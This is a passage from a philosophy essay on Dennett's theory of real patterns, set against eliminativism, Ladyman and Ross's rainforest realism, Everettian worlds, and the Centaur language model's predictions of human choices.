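People can also take the design stance and use gliders as parts. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can. When Dennett wrote, mathematicians had proved that it was possible to build a universal Turing machine in the Life world, and Paul Rendell has since built one. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes how his machine stores a symbol by trapping up to three gliders between streams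 of other gliders. Two long stacks of these traps form the tape, and the table of instructions consists of gliders going round in loops.

In one test reported in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014), the machine multiplied four by four in just over a billion ticks. Someone who can read the machine's symbols could follow the same events as 57,108 steps of 18,960 ticks each. The machine was imitating a simpler one built only for multiplying, so an observer who knows this could follow just the simpler machine's 443 steps. Anyone who knows that the task is four times four can predict the result, sixteen, without following any steps, assuming that the program contains no mistakes and no stray glider breaks the machine.

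A universal machine could also run a chess program. Dennett imagines one playing against itself in the Life world. It would be so vast that a viewer far enough away to see all of it couldn't make out a single glider. But suppose an observer guesses that it is a chess computer and works out which streams of gliders stand for which moves. She can then take the intentional stance, find White's best move and predict which stream will appear next. Dennett compares this with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Rendell's machine needed a billion ticks for a small multiplication, so Dennett probably understated how much calculation the prediction avoids. The prediction will fail if the program plays badly or debris damages the machine.

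The observer has to decide what the gliders stand for before she predicts the move. If she decided afterwards, she could read any stream of gliders as a brilliant move, and her interpretation would be as empty as the beliefs Dennett chose to fit his lectern.

### From Life to minds

The savings are just as great with people. If you throw a brick at someone, anybody can predict that he will duck, but Dennett thinks nobody will ever predict it by tracing light into his eyes and signals along his nerves. The evidence is less direct than it was for the frames, since nobody has written out a bit map of Ruth's life and counted how many bits we save by describing her in terms of her wishes. It comes instead from people's long record of predicting what others will do from what they want, and mostly being right.

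Fodor could accept all of this and still insist on inner sentences. On his view, an orderly process in the brain produces the pattern, and mistakes and distractions partly hide it. Dennett's program made the six frames in the same way, by generating a perfect bar code and then adding noise. If every visible pattern had to arise this way, the success of folk psychology would be good evidence for a matching order in the brain.

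Dennett printed another set of frames to show that it need not. The program began with a blur of black dots that clustered around five evenly spaced lines and thinned out between them. It then picked a random narrow strip, three dots high, and gave all three dots the majority colour. After many repetitions the blur had turned into black bars with fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specified where an edge should go. Close inspection can distinguish the two kinds of frame, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot too far left or right. But for most purposes it is sensible to ignore the difference and call both bar code.

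Dennett uses the sharpened blur to illustrate how putting beliefs into words makes them look distinct. He also explains why behaviour would be orderly. Natural selection favoured wings that worked, so birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics even though no bird contains a statement of them. Evolution and learning could likewise produce people who mostly do what their beliefs and desires make reasonable, without any inner list of rules. Dennett quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who valued Aristotle's account of practical reasoning for describing "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". She thought it generally absurd to treat the account as a description of actual mental processes.

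Dennett argues that finding a predictive pattern of this kind already amounts to finding a causal power. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by can read it, and changing its colour or lettering will matter less than changing what people take it to mean. We can test this by varying the sign and counting customers, which is how we establish causes elsewhere. Someone who thinks that only the underlying physical events cause anything won't be satisfied, but they will also have to deny that the sign's meaning brought in the customers.

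Dennett objects that Fodor's realism goes well beyond the evidence. He doesn't claim to refute it, and none of this does. Ruth's brain might contain a clean inner order, like the program behind the first six frames, or it might work more like the second program. Neuroscientists could perhaps find out which, but Anne's predictions would be equally good either way.

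## Real patterns as a general answer to reduction

Dennett's test for real patterns applies to data of any kind, not just data about minds. Philosophers of science have used it on the problem of reduction, which arises even for a box of water.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, describes a sealed box a few centimetres across. Physicists can treat its contents as about 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description takes six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. They can also treat the contents as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. Fluids don't appear in the theory of atoms, which raises the question of whether there is really a fluid in the box.

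Some philosophers say the two theories describe separate domains and neither is more basic. But physicists have derived much of the fluid's behaviour from that of the atoms, so the theories must be connected. Others say the fluid is simply all the atoms, but the atoms are scattered through empty space and the fluid is continuous. Still others say "fluid" is just a convenient way of talking about atoms. Wallace replies that atoms aren't fundamental either, so by the same reasoning atoms and the physicists who study them would also be just convenient ways of talking.

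His own answer is that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behaviour. He calls the general principle *Dennett's criterion*: a large-scale object is a pattern, and the pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting.

On this view, a thing can be real even if we can explain it entirely from its parts. Franklin and Robertson (2021) defend the same conclusion in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, using the example of the tobacco mosaic virus, a strand of RNA in a coat of 2,130 identical protein units. Biologists can probably explain everything the virus does from its parts, but that doesn't mean the virus isn't real. Similarly, if neuroscientists fully explained Ruth's wish to keep the farm, that alone wouldn't show that she never had it.

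### Rainforest realism

Wallace uses the idea to explain how things at one level, such as fluids or electrons, arise from something at a lower level. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extend it to everything that exists, and think there may be no lowest level. Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting rainforest realism*, quote Ladyman and Ross's slogan that it is "real patterns all the way down".

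Ross calls this view *rainforest realism*. It holds that whatever exists is a real pattern, at any scale where we can find one. The name is a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who preferred "desert landscapes" and wanted to accept only the things our best overall theory has to mention. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, objects that physicists agree their most basic theories are incomplete, so anyone who waits for the final theory before believing in anything cannot yet say what exists.

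A rainforest still needs some rule about what can live in it. Ladyman and Ross say that a pattern is real if it meets two conditions:

1. It is projectible.
2. It has a model that carries information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map, and no physically possible device could work out those data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

A pattern is *projectible* if we can use it to calculate many cases we haven't yet observed. Requiring many cases excludes rules such as "given this input, print that output." A *model* is whatever represents the pattern for us, which matters when we can't inspect the thing itself, as with the inside of the Sun.

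*Logical depth* is the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program, rather than the length of that program. The shortest program for a million coin tosses is long, but the tosses have little depth because the computer only has to copy them out. The state of a crowded Life grid after a billion ticks may have a very short program, containing just the rule and the starting position, yet be very deep because the computer has to work through the ticks.

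The last part of condition 2, the *non-redundancy* requirement, excludes a pattern if a simpler one would give us the same data. The words "physically possible device" exclude calculators that no physical observer could build or consult.

A kitchen table meets both conditions. If one end can support a cup, we can predict that the other end can too, and that the table will still support one tomorrow. We could calculate this from the table's atoms, but with far more work. A market for farmland also meets both conditions. If several of Ruth's neighbours put their land up for sale at once, offers for her farm will probably fall, and we can predict this without knowing who the buyers are. If only two people ever traded there, it would be easier to ask each what they would pay, and talk of a market would add nothing. Ladyman makes a similar point about gases. A few particles in a vast space are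 not a gas, so what exists depends partly on the scale we consider.

Ruth's wish is projectible, because her children can use it to predict how she will respond to surveyors and "for sale" signs she has never seen. It is harder to say whether the wish is redundant.

Ross had already applied Dennett's idea to economics in 1995. Economists describe an agent by a consistent ranking of options, and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg had argued that this ties economics to beliefs and desires, which don't correspond to anything orderly in the brain. On Ross's approach, beliefs and desires needn't correspond to anything in the brain if the ranking captures a real pattern in choices. A firm can also be an agent, since it can have a consistent ranking, and somebody whose preferences change completely over forty years may be better described as several agents in succession.

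In the 2010 symposium, Kyle Stanford raises a difficulty for the whole approach. Ladyman and Ross say that scientific theories make successful new predictions because they describe the real structure of relations among events. Stanford thinks this only restates the success, since having that structure just means that the relations continue to hold in new cases. Likewise, saying that predictions about Ruth work because there is a pattern doesn't explain much unless we can also say why there is a pattern. Dennett answers that question by appealing to evolution and learning, but this answer comes from biology and psychology, not from the definition of a real pattern.

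### Quantum worlds

Wallace's most controversial use of Dennett's criterion is in quantum mechanics. Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, explains it with a gentle version of Schrödinger's cat. A particle is in a mixture, or *superposition*, of two states, "up" and "down". A device measures it, and on one result the device releases an anaesthetic. The equations then put the cat into a superposition too:

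*c*₁ |up, awake⟩ + *c*₂ |down, asleep⟩

The numbers *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the weights of the two parts. Nobody sees a cat in such a state. In the 1950s the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the equations are nevertheless right and that both parts continue to exist, each with an observer who sees only one result. Wallace argues that each part is a real world.

The difficulty is that mathematics allows us to divide up the same state in other ways. We can define

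|A⟩ = |up, awake⟩ + |down, asleep⟩ and |B⟩ = |up, awake⟩ − |down, asleep⟩

and write the state as a mixture of A and B. Neither of these contains a cat that is definitely awake or definitely asleep. Why should the worlds be the awake part and the asleep part, and not A and B?

Part of Wallace's answer is *decoherence*, the process by which contact with air, light and other surroundings stops the awake and asleep parts from interfering with each other. Collisions with air molecules do this to a speck of dust in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Afterwards each part behaves almost exactly as ordinary physics predicts a cat will, while A and B do not. The awake and asleep parts are therefore useful for prediction and explanation, which makes them real by Dennett's criterion.

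Mulder accepts the physics but thinks the criterion requires three further assumptions. Wallace has to assume that one theory can reduce to another when their mathematics matches, even if nobody has translated the concepts of one into those of the other. He has to select patterns from all those in the equations by how useful they are. He also has to treat the selected patterns as actual large-scale objects because they behave like such objects, which Mulder calls taking the *classical stance*. Decoherence shows that one way of dividing the state has special behaviour, but it doesn't show that the other patterns are less real. Mulder doesn't reject the assumptions, and says they may be worth accepting.

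Dennett's original use of the idea avoids some of this trouble. Ruth's telephone calls happen in ordinary space, whereas Wallace's patterns are in an abstract mathematical space, and philosophers disagree about what that space represents. But the worry about usefulness affects both. Dennett's compression test requires only that a shorter description exist, while Wallace's version requires that theories mentioning the pattern be useful. If useful means useful to creatures like us, we need a further argument that usefulness to us is a guide to what exists.

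### Is every pattern real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can write any data set *E* as a pattern plus a remainder:

*E* = *A* + *R*

We can choose anything we like for *A*, because *R* will make up the difference. Scientists already use several such divisions at once. The sea's surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the planet's mass is unevenly distributed. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of things like currents and winds. Somebody studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. Astronomers once ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight,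 and another scientist later used those marks to study the history of the ozone.

McAllister thinks projectibility doesn't help distinguish real patterns from others. He argues that every pattern will also appear in the next data set with some amount of noise, and that any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary. He also argues that since the world caused all the data, it caused every component of them, so if any pattern is real, every pattern is.

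This would be a problem for Ruth's children, because we can describe her life as the pattern "wants to sell the farm" plus a great deal of noise, and that pattern would be as real as the opposite one.

But chance sets a limit that isn't arbitrary. A description that gets half of the black and white dots wrong saves no bits and predicts no better than a coin toss, whatever anyone's purposes are. The claim about causes is also doubtful. If a gauge shows that the tide has risen 5 metres, we can write this as 1,000 metres minus 995, but nothing in the sea raised the water by 1,000 metres. So a total can have a cause without every pair of numbers that adds up to it having one.

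McAllister's criticism of compression is stronger. Even when a pattern has a genuine cause, other causes may add so much noise that a bogus pattern compresses the data better. Dennett can reply that he never asked which pattern compresses best or, as his verdict on frame F showed, what produced a pattern. The criticism is more serious for Ladyman and Ross, because McAllister reads their non-redundancy condition as allowing only one real pattern in each data set, and data about the sea contain at least three.

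Even if we exclude patterns that predict no better than chance, an enormous number remain. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour. A model can be short because it leaves nearly everything out, which is one reason for caution about this view. We can't recover Ruth's movements from the statement that she wants to keep the farm the way we can recover a picture from a compressed file.

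In work on when a physical system counts as running a program, Millhouse proposed measuring the simplicity of the *interpretation*. An interpretation has two parts. One matches the system's physical states with steps in the program, and the other matches the program's inputs with things somebody could do to the system. Together they must give the right results even for inputs nobody tried. Millhouse measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states both parts, and the shorter interpretation is better.

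This counts heavily against treating a rock as a chess computer. We could make a dictionary that matches each state of the rock with a move, but the dictionary itself would have to contain all the chess. It also counts against the interpretation that Ruth wants to sell her farm, which needs a separate explanation for each buyer she sends away. The interpretation that she wants to keep it needs hardly any. The measure ranks interpretations, but it doesn't determine how short one must be for the pattern to be real.

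Ladyman adds that real things usually show up in several independent kinds of evidence, whereas we can detect a glider only in the cells of the Life grid. Scientists who had doubted that atoms exist accepted them when quite different experiments gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a sample. Ruth's wish meets this standard reasonably well, because it shows up in what she says, what she signs and what upsets her.

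### Could another pattern make desires redundant?

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, found that Ladyman and Ross's second condition lets in patterns it should exclude. They imagine a data set in which a series of three random 200-megabyte blocks occurs twice. The first block is a real pattern because it repeats. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that block, the result still carries information about the data, and nothing shorter than the padded block can reproduce the whole data set, so it also meets the condition.

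Their repair uses *K*(*D* | *P*), the length of the shortest program that prints the data *D* when it has the pattern *P* to work from. A pattern *Q* is dispensable for *D* if there is another pattern *P* such that:

- *K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*), so that *Q* adds nothing once we have *P*;
- *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*), so that *P* is simpler.

A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it is indispensable. The data must come from actual research, because otherwise we could make any pattern real by writing it down twice. The padded block fails this test, as does "Ruth wants the farm kept and was born on a Tuesday", if her day of birth carries no information about what she does. The three patterns in the sea can all be real, because each carries information the others lack.

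The repaired test also explains what is wrong with attributing a desire to Dennett's lectern. "It stays put" is simpler than a story about wanting to remain at the centre of the civilised world, and the story adds nothing to it. If Ruth refused every suggestion, "Ruth says no" might replace her wish in the same way. But if she agreed at once to a new barn roof and refuses only plans that would lose the farm, the shorter rule wrongly predicts that she would have refused the roof.

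On this test, only a simpler pattern can make another redundant. A complete description of Ruth's brain might contain all the information that her wish gives us, but it would be vastly longer, so it doesn't make her wish redundant.

The more surprising threat comes from very short descriptions at the lowest level. Suppose we record a Life grid containing one glider for 400 ticks. The rule and the five starting cells can reproduce the record, and they may take fewer bits to state than the glider's shapes and direction. Knowing about gliders wouldn't shorten this description, so the glider would be dispensable for that record. If the laws of nature and the first state of the universe could be stated as briefly, and nothing happened by chance, they could make Ruth's wish dispensable for a complete record of the world.

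Suñé and Martínez measure length because it is the standard choice, and say we could use logical depth instead. The choice matters here because knowing about gliders saves steps even when it saves no bits, and knowing about Ruth's wish saves Anne many more steps. Ladyman and Ross therefore had a good reason to count steps and to consider only devices that could physically exist.

Franklin and Robertson offer a test that doesn't depend on either measure. They require a high-level fact to *screen off* the details beneath it. If *A* is the kettle's boiling, *B* is the water's temperature and *L* is the exact motion of its molecules, then

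*P*(*A* | *B* and *L*) = *P*(*A* | *B*)

where *P* now stands for probability. Once we know that the water has reached 100°C, the details of the motion don't change our prediction. Dennett's lost sock centre fails, because we can't tell where it will go next without finding out where each sock has gone.

For Ruth, *A* might be her ringing the lawyer, *B* her beliefs and desires, and *L* the state of her brain. The equation won't hold exactly, since a small stroke or a sleepless night could change what she does without changing what she wants. Franklin and Robertson allow for such exceptions. There would be reason to doubt that desires are real if details of the brain regularly improved our predictions after we had taken her wishes into account, and if those details formed a scheme that covered everything her wishes cover with less work. Churchland expects neuroscience to supply such a scheme.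 Failing to find a separate brain state for each wish wouldn't be enough to raise that doubt.

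## Would a perfect physical predictor make beliefs and desires dispensable?

Suppose somebody could predict every movement Ruth will ever make from the physics of her body and her surroundings. An eliminativist could then argue that nobody needs to believe in her wishes:

1. A detailed enough physics or neuroscience could predict everything people do without mentioning beliefs or desires.
2. If we can predict everything without mentioning a thing, we have no reason to believe in it.
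3. So we have no reason to believe in beliefs and desires.

This argument reverses a principle of Quine's, which Fodor relied on, that we should accept the existence of whatever our best theories need. It is awkward for Dennett because he defends beliefs on the grounds that they make predictions possible, but also grants that physics could in principle predict any behaviour, leaving aside some quantum complications.

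### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick put the difficulty to Dennett as a story, which Dennett retells in *True Believers*. Imagine Martians who are as far above us in intelligence as clever engineers are above thermostats. Where we see brokers, buildings and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles. They know physics so well that they can predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the paper tape as the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If people count as believers only because observers find it useful to treat them that way, then people would seem not to be believers for the Martians.

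Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they miss the pattern if they don't see that he or another broker could have ordered the shares with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. Many different devices will fit the socket and run the engine equally well, and nobody understands the engine without realising that. He adds that what people do next sometimes depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, not on their other similarities. If Ruth wants to stop a sale, she might telephone the lawyer, write to him or send Anne.

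A Martian could object that physics covers these cases too. He could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, and find that the market would have done the same. But he would have to repeat the calculation for every movement that could place the order, and the list has no end. If he found a rule for which movements belong on the list, he would have discovered what it is to order shares.

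This is a good reply to the claim that physics could predict everything people do. The Martians have predicted every movement, but they haven't predicted that anybody will order shares, because they don't know that any of the movements count as ordering shares. The example is less effective as a defence of belief in particular, because a Martian could perhaps define an order by its effects on the market, without mentioning what anyone thinks. Dennett's point supports beliefs and desires only where they are what the different movements have in common, as with Ruth's three ways of reaching her lawyer, and Bennett's unity condition requires the same.

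### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

In Dennett's second example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen next. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets her husband, repeats that he'll be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two human beings will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it.

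The Martian makes the same prediction but needs far more information. For instance, he has to calculate that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid hitting another vehicle. As far as he can tell, the Earthling knows none of this, so he would wonder how the Earthling knew that the human being who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

Dennett compares the Martian's bafflement to the feeling that some events are fated to happen whatever anybody does. He thinks fatalists are wrong but almost right, because some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". If one road is blocked, Mr Gardner will take another, and if the first shop is shut, he'll probably try a second. The Earthling can ignore these details because they make little difference to where the car ends up.

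When Dennett gave the lecture in Oxford, someone in the audience pointed out that the Earthling is a physical object too, so the Martian could predict the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agrees, but he thinks the Martian would see the words appear as if on a Ouija board, with no idea how a mechanism so cut off from the road had produced a true sentence about the car. This seems right to me only as a point about explanation, since the Martian's own predictions would all still be correct.

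Dennett points out a flaw in the contest. The Martian treats the Earthling as an opponent who believes his own prediction and wants to win, so he already takes the intentional stance towards one human being. Dennett suggests fixing this by disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but he also thinks it shows that Martians who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must see themselves and one another as intentional systems. They can study themselves as physical objects too, but they can't do only that if they want to learn what a colleague knows.

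It follows that the Martians have the concepts of belief and desire and could apply them to us. The Martians are believers themselves, so the story can't describe a world without believers. But this doesn't show that human beings are believers, and a way of thinking can be wrong even if intelligent beings can't avoid it. Churchland could say that the Martians, like us, describe themselves with a false theory they haven't yet replaced. The dispensability argument also doesn't need Martians, since a vast computer could print the same predictions without having any view of itself.

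### Churchland's wager

Churchland expects the better predictor to come from neuroscience. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes this as a bet that neuroscientists will find a pattern so clearly superior to folk psychology that everyone will switch to it, except perhaps in daily life.

Dennett accepts that a physical predictor might make beliefs and desires dispensable, but he denies that the general progress of science makes this likely. A description of every neuron would certainly predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but it would be close to a bit map of the brain and too cumbersome for most people to want. In his view, predictions from physics are more accurate than predictions from design, which are more accurate than predictions from beliefs and desires. Each gain in accuracy, however, makes the method harder to apply to different cases and usually requires an unbearable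 amount of calculation. To replace folk psychology, Churchland needs a scheme that is more accurate and nearly as easy to use on as many things. Dennett suggests he would bet against one.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this is unfair to Churchland, who is relying on more than a hunch. Churchland wants a complete explanation of behaviour and thinks science should aim for one even if it takes millennia, so the length of the calculations wouldn't make him give up that aim.

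### Can cost settle what exists?

Champagne calls the physical description the long route and the intentional one the short route. If you were texting someone about what a woman is doing, listing the position and velocity of every particle in her body would run up an enormous bill, while "she's in the kitchen, ringing the lawyer" would cost almost nothing.

The eliminativist can reply that the effort physical prediction takes is only a problem for us. Matter itself contains no noise, because noise is only a mismatch between things and someone's description of them. The shorter description, in terms of beliefs and desires, also loses information, since we couldn't work out the particles from it. On this view, anyone who wants to know what exists should use the physical description, however slow it is to work with.

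Champagne answers that no science works by recording every detail. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the records of planets' positions and leave out a great deal. If leaving things out disqualified a description, it would disqualify neuroscience as well as folk psychology.

This answer shows that eliminativists can't reject beliefs merely because talk of beliefs is a shortcut, but it doesn't show that every useful shortcut picks out something real. To decide which ones do, we have to separate the effort a calculation takes from the pattern that makes a shortcut possible. Effort depends on who is calculating, and a faster computer reduces it. But Mrs Gardner's few sentences are enough to predict the car's arrival however difficult the longer calculation is. So Dennett's remarks about effort give people a reason to keep using folk psychology, while his case that beliefs exist has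 to rest on the pattern. How to measure that pattern is still disputed, since a very short set of physical laws might make it redundant if we count the bits in a description rather than the steps in a calculation.

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended beliefs in another way in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He held that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world. If he is right, the absence of beliefs from an exact list of particles is not evidence that they aren't real.

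### Centaur

Nobody can build Nozick's Martians, but psychologists have trained a computer model, Centaur, to predict human choices across a wide range of experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. A typical line records which key a participant pressed and how many points this won. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

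They tested it on participants who were not in its training data, and then on new kinds of task. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
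| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. This is impressive, but far short of predicting the Dow Jones from the behaviour of particles.

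Centaur could also see the person's actual choices so far before each prediction, which made predicting easier. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often for fifty turns before the other does. The rule "they'll do what they did last time" predicts most of a player's choices, but a simulated player who follows it may never switch machines. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play on the basis of its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur won about as many points as people in that task, so similar scores can result from different behaviour.

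In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University removed the instructions that told participants what to do. They report that Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks they tried, even when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial regularities, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate. But its predictions were better with the original instructions, so the instructions had some effect.

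This is some evidence for the dispensability argument. In a short, repetitive task, a model can predict people fairly well without any statement of their goals. It is weak evidence about Ruth, because her ways of protecting the farm look much less alike than a series of key presses.

Centaur doesn't do what the Martians do, either. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that it performs the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. It can therefore predict only those patterns in behaviour that remain when the behaviour is put into words. By putting it into words before training began, the researchers had already done much of the sorting of movements into actions that the General Motors example calls for. "You press C", for example,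 covers every way of moving a finger to the key.

Centaur's success also doesn't show how people make their choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Very different mechanisms can evidently produce similar predictions, though whether belief depends on the mechanism is a separate question. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times, and both were very unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they object that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". If they are right, we could have a perfect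 predictor and still have a reason to believe in desires, because we might need them to explain what it predicts.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for an explanation of this kind. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In those cases, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore changed the rule so that people weigh the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together. On a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, where lower is better, the rule's score improved from 181.7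 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The new rule describes people who want the better product and treat the experts' opinions as evidence of which one that is, and it predicted their choices as well as Centaur did.

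## Does belief depend on the machinery inside?

Anne's predictions about her mother would be equally good however Ruth's brain worked. But Ruth's wish may still depend on her brain. If surgeons opened her head and found only a radio receiver, her children would probably wonder whether she had ever wished for anything.

### The person and the parts

In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation. At the *personal level*, we explain what somebody does by what the whole person thinks, wants and feels. At the *subpersonal level*, we explain it by the workings of the person's parts, such as the brain and nerves. Suppose Ruth touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away because it hurts. We can add that she knows where it hurts, but after that there is nothing more to say at the personal level. We can go on to describe her nerves, but Dennett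 thought we would then no longer be talking about pain.

In the 1960s psychologists were already describing parts of people in mental terms. As Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, they divided an ability such as seeing depth into smaller tasks, and spoke of subsystems that evaluate or remember things. Critics objected that only whole people do such things, just as water is wet but its atoms are not. They also objected that explaining a person's intelligence by smaller intelligent agents inside the person only postpones the explanation. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people for the words to fit. He added that each agent can consist of a team of less intelligent ones, until the team members are so simple that nobody needs to describe them as thinking.

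In *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Hornsby (2000) defends a much stricter separation, which she finds in Dennett's 1969 book and thinks he later abandoned. The motion of molecules explains why a heated gas expands, but Hornsby denies that neurons could explain in the same way why Ruth rang the lawyer, because Ruth's reasons make the call understandable and neurons don't have reasons. Neuroscientists can still discover what enables Ruth to move her hand or understand speech.

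Hornsby supports this with a dilemma for Descartes, who thought the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the brain. If the soul moves Ruth's hand directly, it has a magical power to move something at a distance. If it moves the hand by way of the gland, it has to know how glands affect hands, and nobody knows that simply by being able to wave. Hornsby thinks the same dilemma arises if we replace the soul with a piece of brain. Her own explanation of how Ruth moves her hand is that "she just can". The dilemma works against anyone who thinks some small part of the brain does Ruth's trying for her, but it works less well against Dennett's teams, in which no member has to try to move a hand.

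The philosopher José Bermúdez doubts that we can keep the levels so far apart. He distinguishes *vertical* explanations of what makes an ability possible from *horizontal* explanations of what led to a particular event. Hornsby can accept vertical explanations from neuroscience, but Bermúdez argues that some actions, including skilled ones, need horizontal explanations from neuroscience too. Suppose Ruth scrapes a gatepost while reversing the tractor through a gate she has used for forty years. She wanted to miss the post, knew how to, and was paying attention. A brief delay in the signals from her eyes may be the only explanation of why she hit it this time.

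Part of this dispute is about what "subpersonal" means. Drayson points out that Dennett's distinction between personal and subpersonal separates wholes from parts and allows psychological explanations of both. Hornsby's separates explanations that give reasons from explanations that give causes in the nervous system. Other philosophers use "subpersonal" only for states that never enter into reasoning, such as the visual system's calculations for finding edges. Stich called these states *subdoxastic*. Drayson points out that Bermúdez switches between meanings in an argument against Fodor. Bermúdez calls Fodor's inner sentences subpersonal, adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious reflection, and concludes that Fodor can't explain how people evaluate their own thoughts. But inner sentences are subpersonal only in the sense that they belong to a part of the person, while the states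 cut off from reflection are the subdoxastic ones.

Drayson also notes that the distinction by itself doesn't determine how the two kinds of explanation are related. Beliefs might still turn out to be brain states.

### Davidson's argument about laws

Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that no strict law could connect mental descriptions with physical ones. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no qualification such as "other things being equal". In outline, his argument runs:

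1. We can attribute a belief or desire to someone only as part of a larger set, which we adjust so that the person comes out largely consistent and rational.
2. Any single attribution therefore remains open to revision in the light of everything else the person says and does.
3. Physical descriptions answer to different standards, such as those of measurement, and rationality is not among them.
4. A strict law linking a brain state to a belief would settle what the person believes by the physical standards alone.
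5. So there are no strict laws linking mental and physical descriptions.

Suppose neuroscientists propose a law that anyone in brain state B wants to keep the family farm. Ruth is in state B, but she has been begging the buyer to hurry, and everything else she says and does fits a wish to sell. Davidson thinks we should give up the law. One might object that the standards for attributing desires and the standards for identifying brain states could happen to agree in every case. The mind may also not be special here, since geologists don't have strict laws linking rivers to atoms either.

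Davidson added two more premises. Mental events cause physical events, and whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both under some description. When Ruth notices the surveyor and her noticing makes her hand reach for the telephone, a strict law must cover the two events. That law can't be stated in terms of noticing, so her noticing must also have a physical description, and is therefore a physical event. Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*, on which there is only one kind of event, but no strict laws cover events under their mental descriptions.

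On this view, every case of noticing or deciding is something physical, but the cases need not share anything a neuroscientist would recognise. Even if neuroscience had no category that matched wishes, that would be no reason to doubt that Ruth has hers. Hornsby accepts that explanations by reasons are independent of physics, but rejects Davidson's claim that mental events are physical events.

### One pattern or two?

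In *True Believers*, Dennett accuses many defenders of inner sentences of confusing two empirical claims:

- When we describe people from the intentional stance, we pick out an objective pattern in what they do.
- Another pattern, with roughly the same structure, exists in their brains and produces the pattern in what they do.

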